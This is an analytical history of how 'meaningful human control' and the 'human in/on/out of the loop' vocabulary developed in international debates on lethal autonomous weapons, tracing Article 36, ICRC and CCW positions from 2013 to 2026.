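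The commander keeps some control by limiting the search. If the weapon searches a small, fixed area for a short time, she can be expected to know what else is there, judge the risk to civilians and, if necessary, call off the attack. The memorandum therefore enabled delegates to ask not only about the operator's position but also how large an area the weapon searches, for how long, and what objects could match its description of a target. Article 36 argued that states should answer these questions for the weapons they already owned before making claims about future ones. It feared that as sensors improved, armed forces would let weapons run by themselves over ever wider areas and for longer.

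Article 36 revised the memorandum for the CCW's meeting of experts in May 2014. In the November version, it had raised meaningful human control mainly as a question for discussion. In the revision, it asked states to make such control an explicit legal requirement, as it had in the April 2013 paper, and to support a prohibition on weapons that operate without it. The NGO also became less insistent on the word "meaningful", listing "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as terms for the same or similar ideas, and it accepted "judgement" or "involvement" in place of "control".

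Article 36 became stricter about programming. In November it had asked how far computer programming could "operate as a form of 'human' control". In May it asked how far programming could "augment or enable" such control. The new wording drops the possibility that programming could itself be a form of human control.

The May paper added a test of whether the people who plan an attack know enough, and control the weapon enough, to foresee how it will behave and what effects it will have. It also gave a British example, the Brimstone anti-tank missile, which searches with radar for objects that match a target signature in its memory and destroys itself if it finds none. Its users can program it to begin searching only at a given point, or to accept targets only inside a designated area. These limits were not enough in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each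 engagement until impact, and the missile acquired additional mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice of target.

Article 36 ended the paper by citing Heyns in support. At a conference in Florence in April 2014, he had proposed that states agree in advance to keep people, "whether in the narrow or wider loop", in "meaningful control" of every decision to launch an attack that might kill. He used "loop" for where the human is and "meaningful control" for what the human must have there. The proposal also fixed a weakness in his 2013 report, in which he had asked only that a human "somewhere" take the decision. Under the new proposal, that person could be in the wider loop but had to exercise control over each launch.

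### The elaboration of 2016

Two papers for the CCW's April 2016 meeting set out the concept at greater length. One of them, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff, started from two premises. The first was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second was that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. More control than that is necessary, and "meaningful" stands for the threshold that states still have to set.

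They proposed four elements that contribute to control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

The last three develop the requirements of April 2013. The first is new and extends the demand for control to designers and manufacturers, who must build weapons that their users can understand and that do not fail catastrophically. Roff and Moyes therefore divided control into layers that apply before, during and after the use of force. Good design and a system of accountability support control during an attack but cannot replace it.

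Their account of intervention is permissive. "Timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention could come from "another system, process, or human", so a machine that stops another machine would meet that part of the test. A human must still initiate the use of the weapon while the information behind the decision remains relevant. Article 36 (2016) wrote in the companion background paper that some capacity to intervene may be necessary when a weapon operates for a longer period. An override is therefore neither always required nor sufficient. A missile that nobody can recall may be under meaningful control if its flight is short and its user is well informed.

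Both papers gave most attention to the meaning of "attack". IHL requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the objective, choose suitable means and cancel the attack if circumstances change. Article 36 argued that these duties fall on people, so a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. But the law does not define how large or how long a single attack can be. If a commander sends a weapon against a group of armoured vehicles in a confined area that she knows well, one judgement could reasonably cover them all. The more widely the vehicles are scattered, the less she knows about what surrounds each one, and at some point her judgement no longer means much. Yet nothing in the legal term prevents her from calling the whole operation one attack.

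Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would encourage this stretching, and that a single approval would come to cover what had previously needed many. National weapons reviews could not prevent this, because the weapon would change the standard used to review it. Roff and Moyes therefore placed the required control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgement, so a general's approval of a campaign would not count as control over the attacks within it.

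Article 36's argument is partly circular. It wanted meaningful control over each attack in order to stop the concept of an attack from expanding, but what counts as control over each attack depends on where one attack ends and another begins. The requirement for information avoids this problem, because a commander's ability to predict what will happen sets a limit that does not depend on the legal label. Article 36 reasoned that in equally complex surroundings a larger area or a longer period always means less control, though a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small one on land. On this reasoning, the Harpy's two and a half hours in the air are a stronger objection to it than its simple sensor. The papers give no figure for the maximum area or time, and Roff and Moyes acknowledged that drawing the line would be a political choice.

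Article 36 was impatient with critics who found "meaningful" vague. It argued that any alternative, such as "appropriate" or "effective", would be just as vague until states had settled what control required, and it suspected that some diplomats simply disliked a formula that states had not devised. It still preferred "meaningful" because the word was general, came from principle and suggested human meaning rather than bureaucratic procedure. The complaint has lasted, and a proposal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) would replace the word with "mindful". Article 36's reply is fair but incomplete. In 2013 it had criticised the British government for promising "human control" without defining it, and three years later its own standard still lacked a threshold.

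It also proposed to build the standard into the CCW's definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which would be systems with elements of autonomy that operate "without the necessary forms of human control". States would then have had to agree on what control was necessary before they could know which weapons they were discussing. The same missile could meet the definition or not, depending on how people used it.

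### The expert meeting of December 2013

In December 2013, a month after Article 36 circulated its first CCW memorandum, UNIDIR and the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law and human rights, convened experts to discuss armed drones and autonomous weapons under international law. The meeting summary uses all three loop terms to explain what drones and robots are. It also records experts as saying that a human in or on the loop does not guarantee meaningful control.

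The second point closely matches what Article 36 had told CCW delegates in November, and the experts may have taken it from there. But anyone who had read Alston or Heyns on the weakness of supervision could have reached it independently. The two rapporteurs' doubts had been about the human on the loop, and the experts extended them to the human in the loop.

The meeting was part of a research project that led to a longer legal study, which Geneva Academy's *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* lists as a briefing of November 2014. That month, Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) repeated the line about a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop, but replaced "meaningful" with "adequate".

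## The ICRC's expert meeting of March 2014 and its later wording

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, in a report on how contemporary armed conflicts challenge IHL. The report's pages on new weapons do not mention a loop. The ICRC sorted these weapons mainly by what the machine could do. A remote-controlled weapon needs an operator to activate, direct and fire it. An automated one, such as a sentry gun or a sensor-fuzed shell, finds a particular type of target and fires by itself once someone has deployed it. The ICRC reserved "autonomous" for weapons that can learn or adapt as their surroundings change, and wrote that nobody had yet armed such a system. By these definitions the Harpy was probably an automated weapon, because it compares radar signals with stored criteria and does not learn.

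In 2011, the ICRC was concerned that operators of remote-controlled weapons might receive more information than they could process, or have to supervise several systems at once. Alston had raised the problem of controlling several aircraft a year earlier, when he discussed the human on the loop.

In April 2013 an ICRC representative attended the London conference of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as an observer, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*. On 2 September the ICRC published a set of questions and answers. The French version, *Armes autonomes* (2013), opens with the prospect that machines operating without human intervention might take decisions to kill on the battlefield. This wording, too, describes the machine without specifying the human's position. A footnote in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the full report of its first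 expert meeting, dates the questions and answers to 9 February 2013. Someone probably misread "02-09-2013" as an American date. The error puts the text two months before Heyns's report instead of nearly five months after it.

### The American classes and the loop terms

The expert meeting took place in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014. Government experts from 21 states attended, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom. The 13 independent experts included Heyns, Asaro, Arkin and Sharkey, who presented a paper on human supervisory control. The Chatham House Rule applied, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The ICRC (2014) published a summary on 9 May, four days before the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, and attributed most remarks only to "speakers" or "participants".

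The loop terms appear in two places in this summary. One is section 2.3, on existing weapons. There, a speaker is reported as describing three classes of weapon in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, and the summary gives a loop term for each.

| Class in the directive | Loop term in the summary | Example in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Human "out of the loop" | A loitering munition that searches a specified area for targets such as radars |
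| Supervised autonomous weapon system | Human "on the loop" | A defensive system that fires at incoming missiles or rockets |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Human "in the loop" | A homing munition that goes to a target location and searches for targets such as tanks |

The ICRC presented this as one speaker's account of American policy and noted that no internationally agreed definition existed. The summary introduces each loop term with "also referred to as", without identifying who used it. The Pentagon's directive did not use these terms. Schmitt and Thurnher had made the same pairing a year earlier, so the speaker may have been repeating usage already common among specialists.

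The second place is section 2.6, which summarises American and British representatives' presentations of their national policies. The ICRC wrote that US policy recognises the greater risk of moving from "in the loop" through "on the loop" to "out of the loop". The directive contains no such sequence. The wording may have come from the American speaker or from the ICRC's own writer. A diplomat who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that the loop terms were official American vocabulary.

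The sequence is also a poor guide to what the Pentagon allowed, because the kind of force and the target mattered as well as the position of the human. According to the same section, the directive accepted some unsupervised systems for jamming electronic equipment, because that kind of force and target posed less risk. A supervised weapon that defended a base by targeting people needed special approval. The American speaker added that the policy did not define an "appropriate" level of human judgment and that the level might differ from weapon to weapon.

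### The homing munition

The label "in the loop" fits the third row of the table badly, because it implies that somebody has commanded an attack on a particular target. The munition in the summary flies to a location and searches for a category of target. If it finds four tanks there, it selects one, and nobody has commanded an attack on that tank. The loitering munition in the first row also searches an area for a type of target, yet it is labelled "out of the loop".

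The summary left out the Pentagon's reason for its classification, a condition in the directive that the full report quotes in a footnote. A homing munition that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures designed to ensure, as far as possible, that its seeker will detect only targets a person has selected. The same missile can therefore fall into either class, depending on how it is used. A crew that locates a column of tanks and times its shot so that the seeker switches on above them has selected those targets, but a crew that fires into a valley where there might be tanks has not.

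The American speaker also listed the intercontinental ballistic missile as semi-autonomous. This case is easier because people have chosen exactly what the missile will hit, even though they may be on another continent.

Before the meeting, the ICRC had circulated a background paper that did not necessarily represent its institutional position. The paper listed homing munitions, sensor-fuzed munitions and missiles such as the Brimstone among weapons that already had some autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. It excluded munitions that use a laser or satellite signals to reach a specific target chosen in advance. The ICRC later printed the paper and the summary in one volume, which therefore describes homing munitions both as having a human in the loop and as able to choose a target after launch.

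### Critical functions

For the meeting, the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can independently select and attack targets. It called acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions", and counted a weapon as autonomous if it had autonomy in these, whether or not it had autonomy in other functions.

Writers on military robots often placed them on a continuum from remote-controlled through automated to autonomous, much as Heyns had in 2013. In its background paper, the ICRC doubted that this was useful, because one weapon can combine remote control of some functions with autonomy in others. An armed drone described as remote-controlled may take off, land, navigate and respond to a lost communications link without its pilot, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and fires. A gun fixed to a ship's deck may be a much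 simpler machine, but in automatic mode it chooses targets and fires by itself.

The new definition also dropped the ICRC's 2011 distinction between automated and autonomous weapons. The background paper said that both can select and attack targets within limits that people have programmed, and that they seem to differ only in how much freedom they have. The definition therefore covered weapons that the ICRC had called automated three years earlier. States could no longer treat autonomous weapons as something that did not yet exist, and could examine how they controlled the ones they already had, as Article 36 had asked CCW delegates to do in November 2013.

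Before settling on its own definition, the ICRC quoted those of the Pentagon, Heyns and Human Rights Watch, including all three loop categories. It concluded that every definition covered weapons that can independently select and attack targets, "with or without human oversight". This was not quite accurate, because Human Rights Watch had excluded well-supervised weapons from its "fully autonomous" class, and the ICRC's own 2011 definition had required a weapon to learn or adapt. The ICRC's later definition, based on the critical functions, does cover supervised weapons. Like the Pentagon's, it puts the main boundary between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, but it does not distinguish "on" from "out of" the loop.

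The definition was at first unclear about weapons that perform some of the critical functions but not others. The SGR-A1, the South Korean sentry gun that Alston had discussed in 2010, apparently has a mode in which it identifies a target and signals a remote operator to authorise the attack. The background paper treated even this mode as having some autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. By 2016 the ICRC had made clear that a weapon meets the definition only if it both selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which excludes a gun that needs an operator's authorisation to attack.

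This greatly affects how many weapons count. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 of them met the ICRC's definition. Another 50 used automatic target recognition to help human operators, who then decided whether to attack.

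### Supervision and control in 2014

One speaker at the March 2014 meeting argued that armed forces need systematic control over the use of force, and would therefore find supervised autonomous weapons more useful than unsupervised ones. A participant questioned how meaningful supervision could be if a person had extremely little time to intervene. Alston and Heyns had expressed the same doubt in their reports. The summary does not name the participant or record any view on how much time would be enough.

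"Supervised" had two meanings at the meeting. A speaker on civilian robotics used "supervised autonomy" for an arrangement in which people keep the decisions that require complex reasoning and judgement, which is closer to having a human in the loop. In the session on existing weapons, "supervised" meant having a human on the loop.

Participants also discussed what influences how much autonomy is acceptable in existing weapons. The summary lists nine factors:

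- the task
- the type of target
- the type of force
- the surroundings
- how easily the weapon can tell targets apart in them
- how people interact with the weapon and oversee it
- how freely it can move
- how long it operates
- how predictable and reliable it is

The loop terms describe only the sixth of these factors. A Patriot battery with an alert crew and the same battery beside a busy civilian air route have the human in the same place in the loop, but they differ in at least two of the others.

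The phrase "meaningful human control" came up mainly when participants discussed what the law should require. The ICRC reported that they recognised the importance of human control over selecting and attacking targets, but were less clear about what would make it meaningful. Some wanted a legal norm that would require and define it, while others thought existing law was sufficient. The highlights at the front of the summary mention meaningful human control twice but do not mention the loop terms.

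The ICRC presented these highlights to the CCW on 13 May 2014 and then asked states six questions, again without using the loop terms. It asked how broad the discussion should be, what lessons existing weapons offered, and how greater autonomy would affect compliance with IHL. It also asked whether autonomous weapons were ethically acceptable, and whether they were necessary, since armed forces might be able to do the same tasks by remote control.

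The remaining question was "What is 'meaningful human control'?" The ICRC wanted to know whether the required level of control was the same in all circumstances and how states would put the concept into practice. It had made the phrase one of the main items on its list thirteen months after the NGO Article 36 published it, though it had not endorsed Article 36's answer. The loop terms were still in the full summary, which the ICRC was making available at the meeting.

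### The second expert meeting, 2016

In March 2016 the ICRC held a second meeting, near Geneva, with 20 states and 14 individual experts. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), it explained there that it based its definition on the human's role, not on the "degree of autonomy". The loop categories also describe the human's role, but the ICRC asked only whether a person intervenes in selecting and attacking targets, and left the quality of any supervision to be examined afterwards.

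Some participants thought the definition too broad to serve as a basis for regulation, because it covered weapons that states considered lawful. The ICRC replied, in effect, that it had included such weapons deliberately, because it wanted to find out what made some existing weapons acceptable. It was not proposing to ban everything the definition covered.

In a presentation on the C-RAM, for example, the speaker said that the commander retains the decision to attack because he decides when to activate the system, oversees it while it runs and can switch it off. The system's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out the zones in which it will fire. The system's rounds self-destruct if they miss.

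Someone asked whether the C-RAM's speed realistically leaves time for a person to intervene. A speaker answered that the system operates for limited periods and, in reply to another question, said that nobody had reported any collateral damage in the previous 11 years. Neither answer explained how a person could stop a mistaken burst. The answers suggest that civilians' protection comes mostly from the zones, the ammunition and the short periods of use, and much less from the operator's veto. A description of the C-RAM as a weapon with a human on the loop leaves out all three of these main protections.

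In March 2016, a speaker used the word "loop" in its older sense, the targeting cycle itself, when warning against delegating too many tasks in that cycle to machines. The speaker argued that people might give up the decision to kill by handing over many small steps, even if they kept some formal role in the process.

The following month the ICRC (2016) gave the CCW a paper that divides human control into three stages: developing and programming a weapon, deciding to activate it, and operating it. The ICRC thought people clearly had control in the first two stages. It asked whether this could make up for little or no control once the weapon was selecting and attacking targets by itself.

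Heyns had raised the same question in his account of the "wider loop". In 2016 the ICRC left it unanswered but listed eight characteristics of a weapon and its use on which the answer would depend, including the task, the surroundings, the area and time of operation, and whether the weapon can change its own behaviour. The possibility of human supervision was last on the list, and the ICRC said that intervention could reduce risk. The most important test was whether people could predict the outcome of using the weapon.

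The ICRC then pressed states to be more specific. In *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, presented at the first GGE meeting in 2017, the ICRC treated the need to retain human control as common ground and called for limits on autonomy. Before the CCW's annual meeting in November 2018, it asked that the GGE's next mandate focus on the type and degree of control required.

### "Human on the loop" as a minimum, 2019

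The loop vocabulary returned in August 2019, in a paper by the ICRC itself. The paper followed a round table in June 2018, which the ICRC had held with specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence to learn from civilian systems such as autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars. It used "human-on-the-loop" in its usual sense of supervisory control. The paper's executive summary, which the ICRC also submitted to the GGE, uses "on the loop" three times but does not mention "in the loop" or "out of the loop".

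The ICRC attached conditions to the term "on the loop". A person supervising a machine needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a communications link or physical controls. The first two conditions address doubts about supervision that Heyns raised in 2013. A C-RAM operator with half a second to react might still be on the loop in the descriptive sense, but would probably fail the time condition.

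The ICRC wrote that even supervision that met the conditions was "not a panacea". People tend to trust a machine too much (automation bias) and can lose track of what is happening around it. They may also feel less responsible for harm when a machine stands between them and the act, an effect specialists call a moral buffer. More time to intervene would not necessarily solve any of these problems.

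The ICRC then went further and called human-on-the-loop supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for dealing with unpredictable weapons. A category that had described how people operate a Patriot had become part of a demanding standard. The ICRC noted that a person supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, so most would have met the standard, at least on paper. A Harpy that its crew cannot contact after launch would not, and neither would a sensor-fuzed shell, which nobody can call back once it is fired. Article 36's 2016 papers had been more permissive about weapons without an override.

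There is good reason for the stricter view, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, so circumstances can change in unforeseen ways after activation. But the ICRC did not say how much time was enough, and time is the condition that a fast defensive weapon is most likely to fail. The ICRC also relied on limits on the weapon's task, surroundings, area and period of operation.

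### From control to specific limits, 2021–2026

In May 2021 the ICRC called for new, legally binding rules for the first time. Until then it had left open whether limits should take the form of law, policy standards or shared practices. The ICRC (2021) proposed to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings. It would limit other autonomous weapons' targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, and their use where civilians are present. States would also have to ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". This last requirement keeps most of what the ICRC had called human-on-the-loop control two years earlier, although the 2021 position uses neither the loop terms nor the phrase "meaningful human control".

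The phrase "critical functions" appears in that position only in the titles of earlier reports, though the idea behind it remains. The ICRC now offered a simpler test based on whether a person chooses the specific target. Some of the missiles and sensor-fuzed munitions used against tanks and warships are autonomous weapons by this test, and the ICRC listed them as such. The test largely settles the ambiguity of 2014. A homing munition sent to find any tank in an area is autonomous because nobody has chosen the tank, while one fired at a tank the crew has already chosen is not.

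The 2021 text is less consistent about supervision. The ICRC wrote that operators of almost all existing autonomous weapons can "authorize, override, veto or deactivate" them as needed. But a weapon that needs authorisation for each strike has a human in the loop, and the ICRC's own definition of autonomous weapons excludes it. The inconsistency probably arises because many of these systems have several modes and are autonomous in only some.

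In a submission to the UN Secretary-General in March 2024, the ICRC said that the need for human control should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty even if the treaty did not explicitly require "human control". Negotiators could then agree on the size of an area or a list of permitted targets without first agreeing on what "meaningful" means. They would still have to argue about the limits, but a limit in kilometres or hours is easier to check than whether control is "meaningful".

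The ICRC set out the legal reasoning at length in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025). In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) reissued it with an executive summary, which defines autonomous weapon systems as those that, "once activated, can select and engage" targets without further human intervention. This is almost exactly the wording of the Pentagon's 2012 directive and of Heyns's paragraph 38. On its web page for the paper, the ICRC attributes this understanding to many states as well as to itself. The executive summary does not mention a loop.

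In the paper, the ICRC also gives its fullest answer to the question it asked in 2016 about programming and activation. Commanders must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints that keep the number of potential outcomes small. Decisions in what Heyns called the wider loop can therefore satisfy the law, provided that the weapon can do very little that its user has not considered.

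The ICRC still wants effective supervision and timely deactivation as well as these constraints, but in 2026 it added "or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization". This seems to allow munitions that nobody can recall, which the 2019 minimum would have excluded. A Brimstone that destroys itself when it finds no target could meet the new wording.

The 2026 paper does not cover decision support systems, the ICRC's term for software that recommends targets to a person who then decides whether to attack. It therefore also excludes Article 36's 2013 example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. That person formally chooses each attack, so the weapon is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition, however little the person knows. The ICRC had said in 2019 that the use of machine learning in decision support systems raised questions of its own.

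## The first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, May 2014

On 15 November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014) quotes the mandate, which does not mention human control or a loop. The meeting took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Its chair, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, had to report on it "under his own responsibility", so delegations did not have to endorse the report.

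UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) called the attendance a record, but the exact figure is uncertain. Wareham gives 87 countries in one place and 86 in another (74 parties and signatories and 12 observers). Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge* also gives 87, but counts only 71 parties and signatories. Simon-Michel added four countries to the list of participants on the last afternoon, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

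In the provisional agenda, the CCW (2014) asked how autonomy differs from automaticity, and what levels of autonomy and predictability exist in robotics. The agenda included no terms for the human's role, and neither "loop" nor "control" appears in it. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, used "control" when he opened the meeting, urging delegates to keep the decision to end life "firmly under human control" (UN Geneva, 2014).

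### What the speakers meant by autonomy

Autonomy was the central theme of the meeting's first day, according to *A cautiously optimistic first day* (Fihn, 2014). Raja Chatila, of the French national research centre CNRS, divided autonomy into collecting data through sensors, interpreting the data, deciding, and acting. Engineers can develop each of these capacities to a different degree, so he called autonomy a "relative notion". He defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "decide and act without the assistance of another agent". He added that realistic tasks in changing situations would need a real-time understanding that machines would not have in the near future.

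Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, asked where the human belongs in the loop. He told delegates that people define autonomous weapons by the level of human control, the machine's complexity or the tasks it performs. The loop terms cover only the first of these. We cannot tell whether a human chooses a weapon's targets just from knowing that it is a simple machine, like a homing torpedo, or a complex one, like a self-navigating drone. Scharre also warned delegates not to anthropomorphise machines, which in his view respond to inputs and do not make "decisions".

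The American delegation agreed, saying that people set the criteria and the machine matches what it detects against them. It wanted to hear more about the spectrum of autonomy but cautioned that there are "no clean dividing lines" on it. The Pentagon's own directive nevertheless divides weapons into three classes and requires senior officials to approve some of them. The two positions are compatible if a government draws such lines only for its own administrative use. A treaty would need lines that other governments accept, and the United States said in its opening statement that it would be "imprudent if not impossible" to define lethal autonomous weapons systems at that stage.

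If machines make no decisions, a person has made all of them by the time the weapon is running. The lawyer Thilo Marauhn took a similar view, treating the launch of the attack as the decisive moment for responsibility. ICRAC, a group of academics, objected that the person launching the weapon hands a decision over to it rather than making the final one. Heyns's "wider loop" had left open in 2013 whether the launch was the final decision.

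Some governments offered definitions anyway. France thought a definition premature, but said that autonomy implies a lack of human supervision, unpredictable actions and a capacity to adapt to changing surroundings. The Netherlands said the central issue was weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without human supervision or intervention". Both descriptions therefore excluded supervised weapons. For example, a Patriot battery in automatic mode, supervised by an alert crew, was an autonomous weapon under the American directive but not under the French or Dutch wording.

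### Norway's definition

Norway, which had not spoken publicly on autonomous weapons before, made the absence of meaningful human control part of its definition. Its *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) defines fully autonomous weapons systems as those that search for, identify and attack targets with lethal force "without a human operator intervening, and without meaningful human control".

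The definition has two conditions, and whether a weapon counts as fully autonomous depends mostly on the second. Norway said that armed forces already used highly automatic weapons, but within such tight limits of space and time that meaningful human control "is ensured". A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself may meet the first condition, but not the second if its limits are tight enough. It is then not fully autonomous, and Norway did not want the meeting to discuss it. The Harpy is harder to classify because it searches for a long time unsupervised, and Norway did not say how tight the limits had to be.

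Norway's main concern was whether anyone could program weapons without meaningful human control to obey the rules of distinction and proportionality. It left that question open and did not say that such weapons were unacceptable. In this statement, Norway used "meaningful human control" to separate the weapons the CCW should examine from those it need not. Two years later, Article 36 proposed a CCW definition built in much the same way.

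On the second day Matthew Waxman, an American law professor, argued that meaningful human control could call many existing systems into doubt. He is right if the phrase requires a person to approve every target, because air defences in automatic mode would fail that test. But if tight limits are enough, as Norway believed, most of those defences would probably pass. Waxman and Norway were applying different thresholds to the same phrase, and no delegation had proposed a way to choose between them.

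### The words delegates used

Wareham summarised remarks by 37 governments, fewer than half of those present, across the opening statements, the sessions and the closing statements. She described her country summaries as thumbnails, not a complete record. They are often paraphrases, so a phrase in a summary may be hers rather than the delegate's. The count below is based on the wording of these summaries.

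| Wording | Governments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "In" or "out of" the loop | Belarus, Czech Republic, Germany, Holy See, Japan, Pakistan, Sweden | 7 |
| "Meaningful human control" | Argentina, Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | 11 |
| Only other phrases about control or supervision | Brazil, Croatia, France, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Spain | 7 |
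| None of these | Australia, China, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Greece, Guatemala, Israel, Italy, Mali, Russia, Sierra Leone, South Africa, South Korea | 14 |

Germany and Pakistan appear in both of the first two rows. The count could be off by a few. Boulanin and Grip worked from the statements that delegations posted, and their *Humanitarian arms control* lists Sweden, Austria and Germany as stressing the need for meaningful human control. Wareham's summaries of Sweden's remarks do not contain the phrase, but they record Sweden saying that humans must continue to make targeting decisions.

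Most of the governments that used a loop term used it to state a rule against taking humans out of the loop, rather than to classify weapons. Germany said that "we cannot take humans out of the loop", and Sweden said that humans should never be out of it. Pakistan called the weapons unethical because there was no longer a human in the loop.

The Czech Republic was the exception, saying it could agree to a ban on search-and-destroy weapons with the human out of the loop, but not to one on air defence. The loop term was useful here because it separated weapons like the Harpy from those that shoot down aircraft. The Czech delegate also doubted that anybody would operate a weapon with the human purely out of the loop. Japan also used the term for a class of weapon when it said it had no plans to develop weapons with humans out of the loop that could commit murder.

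Of the 11 governments recorded as using "meaningful human control", five (Argentina, Austria, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom) approved of the concept or based their own position on it. Austria said that weapons without it contravene IHL. Germany called it important for decisions over life and death, but thought it might be a guide rather than a legal principle. Argentina wanted the talks to concentrate on it because systems that do not exist are difficult to define. The United Kingdom said it was committed to human oversight and meaningful human control over all weapons. Six months later, Lord Astor called the concept "emergent" in Parliament.

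Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland wanted "meaningful human control" explained or discussed further. The Netherlands asked how international law could recognise it. Ireland had said on the first day that control must be effective and not just nominal. The same concern had led Article 36 to add the word "meaningful".

The other two, Pakistan and the United States, objected for nearly opposite reasons. Pakistan found the notion vague and would not accept it as an alternative to a prohibition. The United States said that the phrase did not capture the full range of human activity in developing and using a weapon. It preferred the wording of its directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it said covers development, fielding and use, including a commander's decision to deploy the weapon in particular circumstances. The directive also provided for weapons that could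 destroy themselves or hold fire in unexpected conditions. On this view, much of the human contribution comes before the attack, whereas the NGO Article 36 wanted a person to exercise control over each attack. American delegates returned to this disagreement in later years.

Several governments used their own phrases. France said that a fully autonomous lethal system would run counter to "permanent human control", and Mexico wanted "a significant level of human control". Brazil spoke of meaningful supervision. New Zealand, in the statement that Scoop published, asked about "the role that we as humans need to play" in decisions to use lethal force.

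The Holy See combined the two vocabularies. In the full text reproduced in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), Archbishop Silvano Tomasi said that taking humans "out of the loop" raises ethical questions mainly because it removes "meaningful human involvement in lethal decision-making". He never used the phrase "meaningful human control". He also argued that even if programmers could make a weapon comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality, it would still lack compassion and moral judgement, which nobody can program.

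Five states called for a ban during the meeting: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. None of them is recorded as supporting "meaningful human control", although the NGOs that promoted the phrase also wanted a ban. The governments that supported the phrase did not call for a ban at the meeting. Austria, which went furthest, asked states to freeze existing programmes and not to start new ones. The United Kingdom had openly opposed a ban the year before. Pakistan had some reason for its suspicion, since the phrase was most popular with governments that had not asked for a ban.

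### What the chair reported

Simon-Michel circulated a draft of his four-page report on the last afternoon. Delegations accepted it with minimal edits. They did not debate it, which is usual for a chair's own report. In the technical part, he described autonomy as the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention. According to Boulanin and Grip, he also wrote that levels of autonomy depend on the degree of human engagement and on the weapon's surroundings, its function and the complexity of its tasks. The loop categories cover only the degree of human engagement.

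He reported two opinions on "meaningful human control". The favourable one, which Article 36 later quoted, was that "many interventions stressed" that the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy". Others thought the concept needed further study in the CCW. He did not write that delegations had agreed on it, and even the supporters' recommendation was modest.

His word "interventions" also matters, because an intervention is a single speech and one delegation can make several. Germany alone raised meaningful human control in at least three sessions. NGOs also intervened, nine of them on the first day. But Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reported him as noting that "many delegations" found the notion useful, and presented this as an "emerging consensus". Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International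 League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a member of the campaign. Wareham's report makes the same two changes.

### Was the phrase the main common ground?

As the meeting closed, Acheson wrote in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity* that the need to maintain meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions had emerged as "the primary point of common ground". Wareham repeated the sentence almost word for word in September and added that most nations that spoke had highlighted this need.

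Both writers belonged to the campaign, which had made the phrase a central message of its work for the meeting. The campaign sent 40 people and held a side event every day, each attended by more than 100 delegates. The writers were well placed to follow the discussion, but they also had reason to read their phrase into what others said. Wareham's list of supporters includes Croatia, France and Mexico, but in her own summaries Croatia spoke of "human control", and France and Mexico used the wording quoted above. She also wrote that Norway saw meaningful human control as limited in some existing weapons, when Norway had said that it was ensured. She thought only India and the United States seemed hesitant about the idea in the closing session, although she recorded Pakistan's objection there.

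By her own summaries, 11 of 37 governments used the phrase and about five of them supported it. "Most" is fair only if it counts every call for human control, supervision or judgement, and even then the total is about half. Human Rights Watch was more careful, writing in its 16 May press release that "numerous governments" had expressed support.

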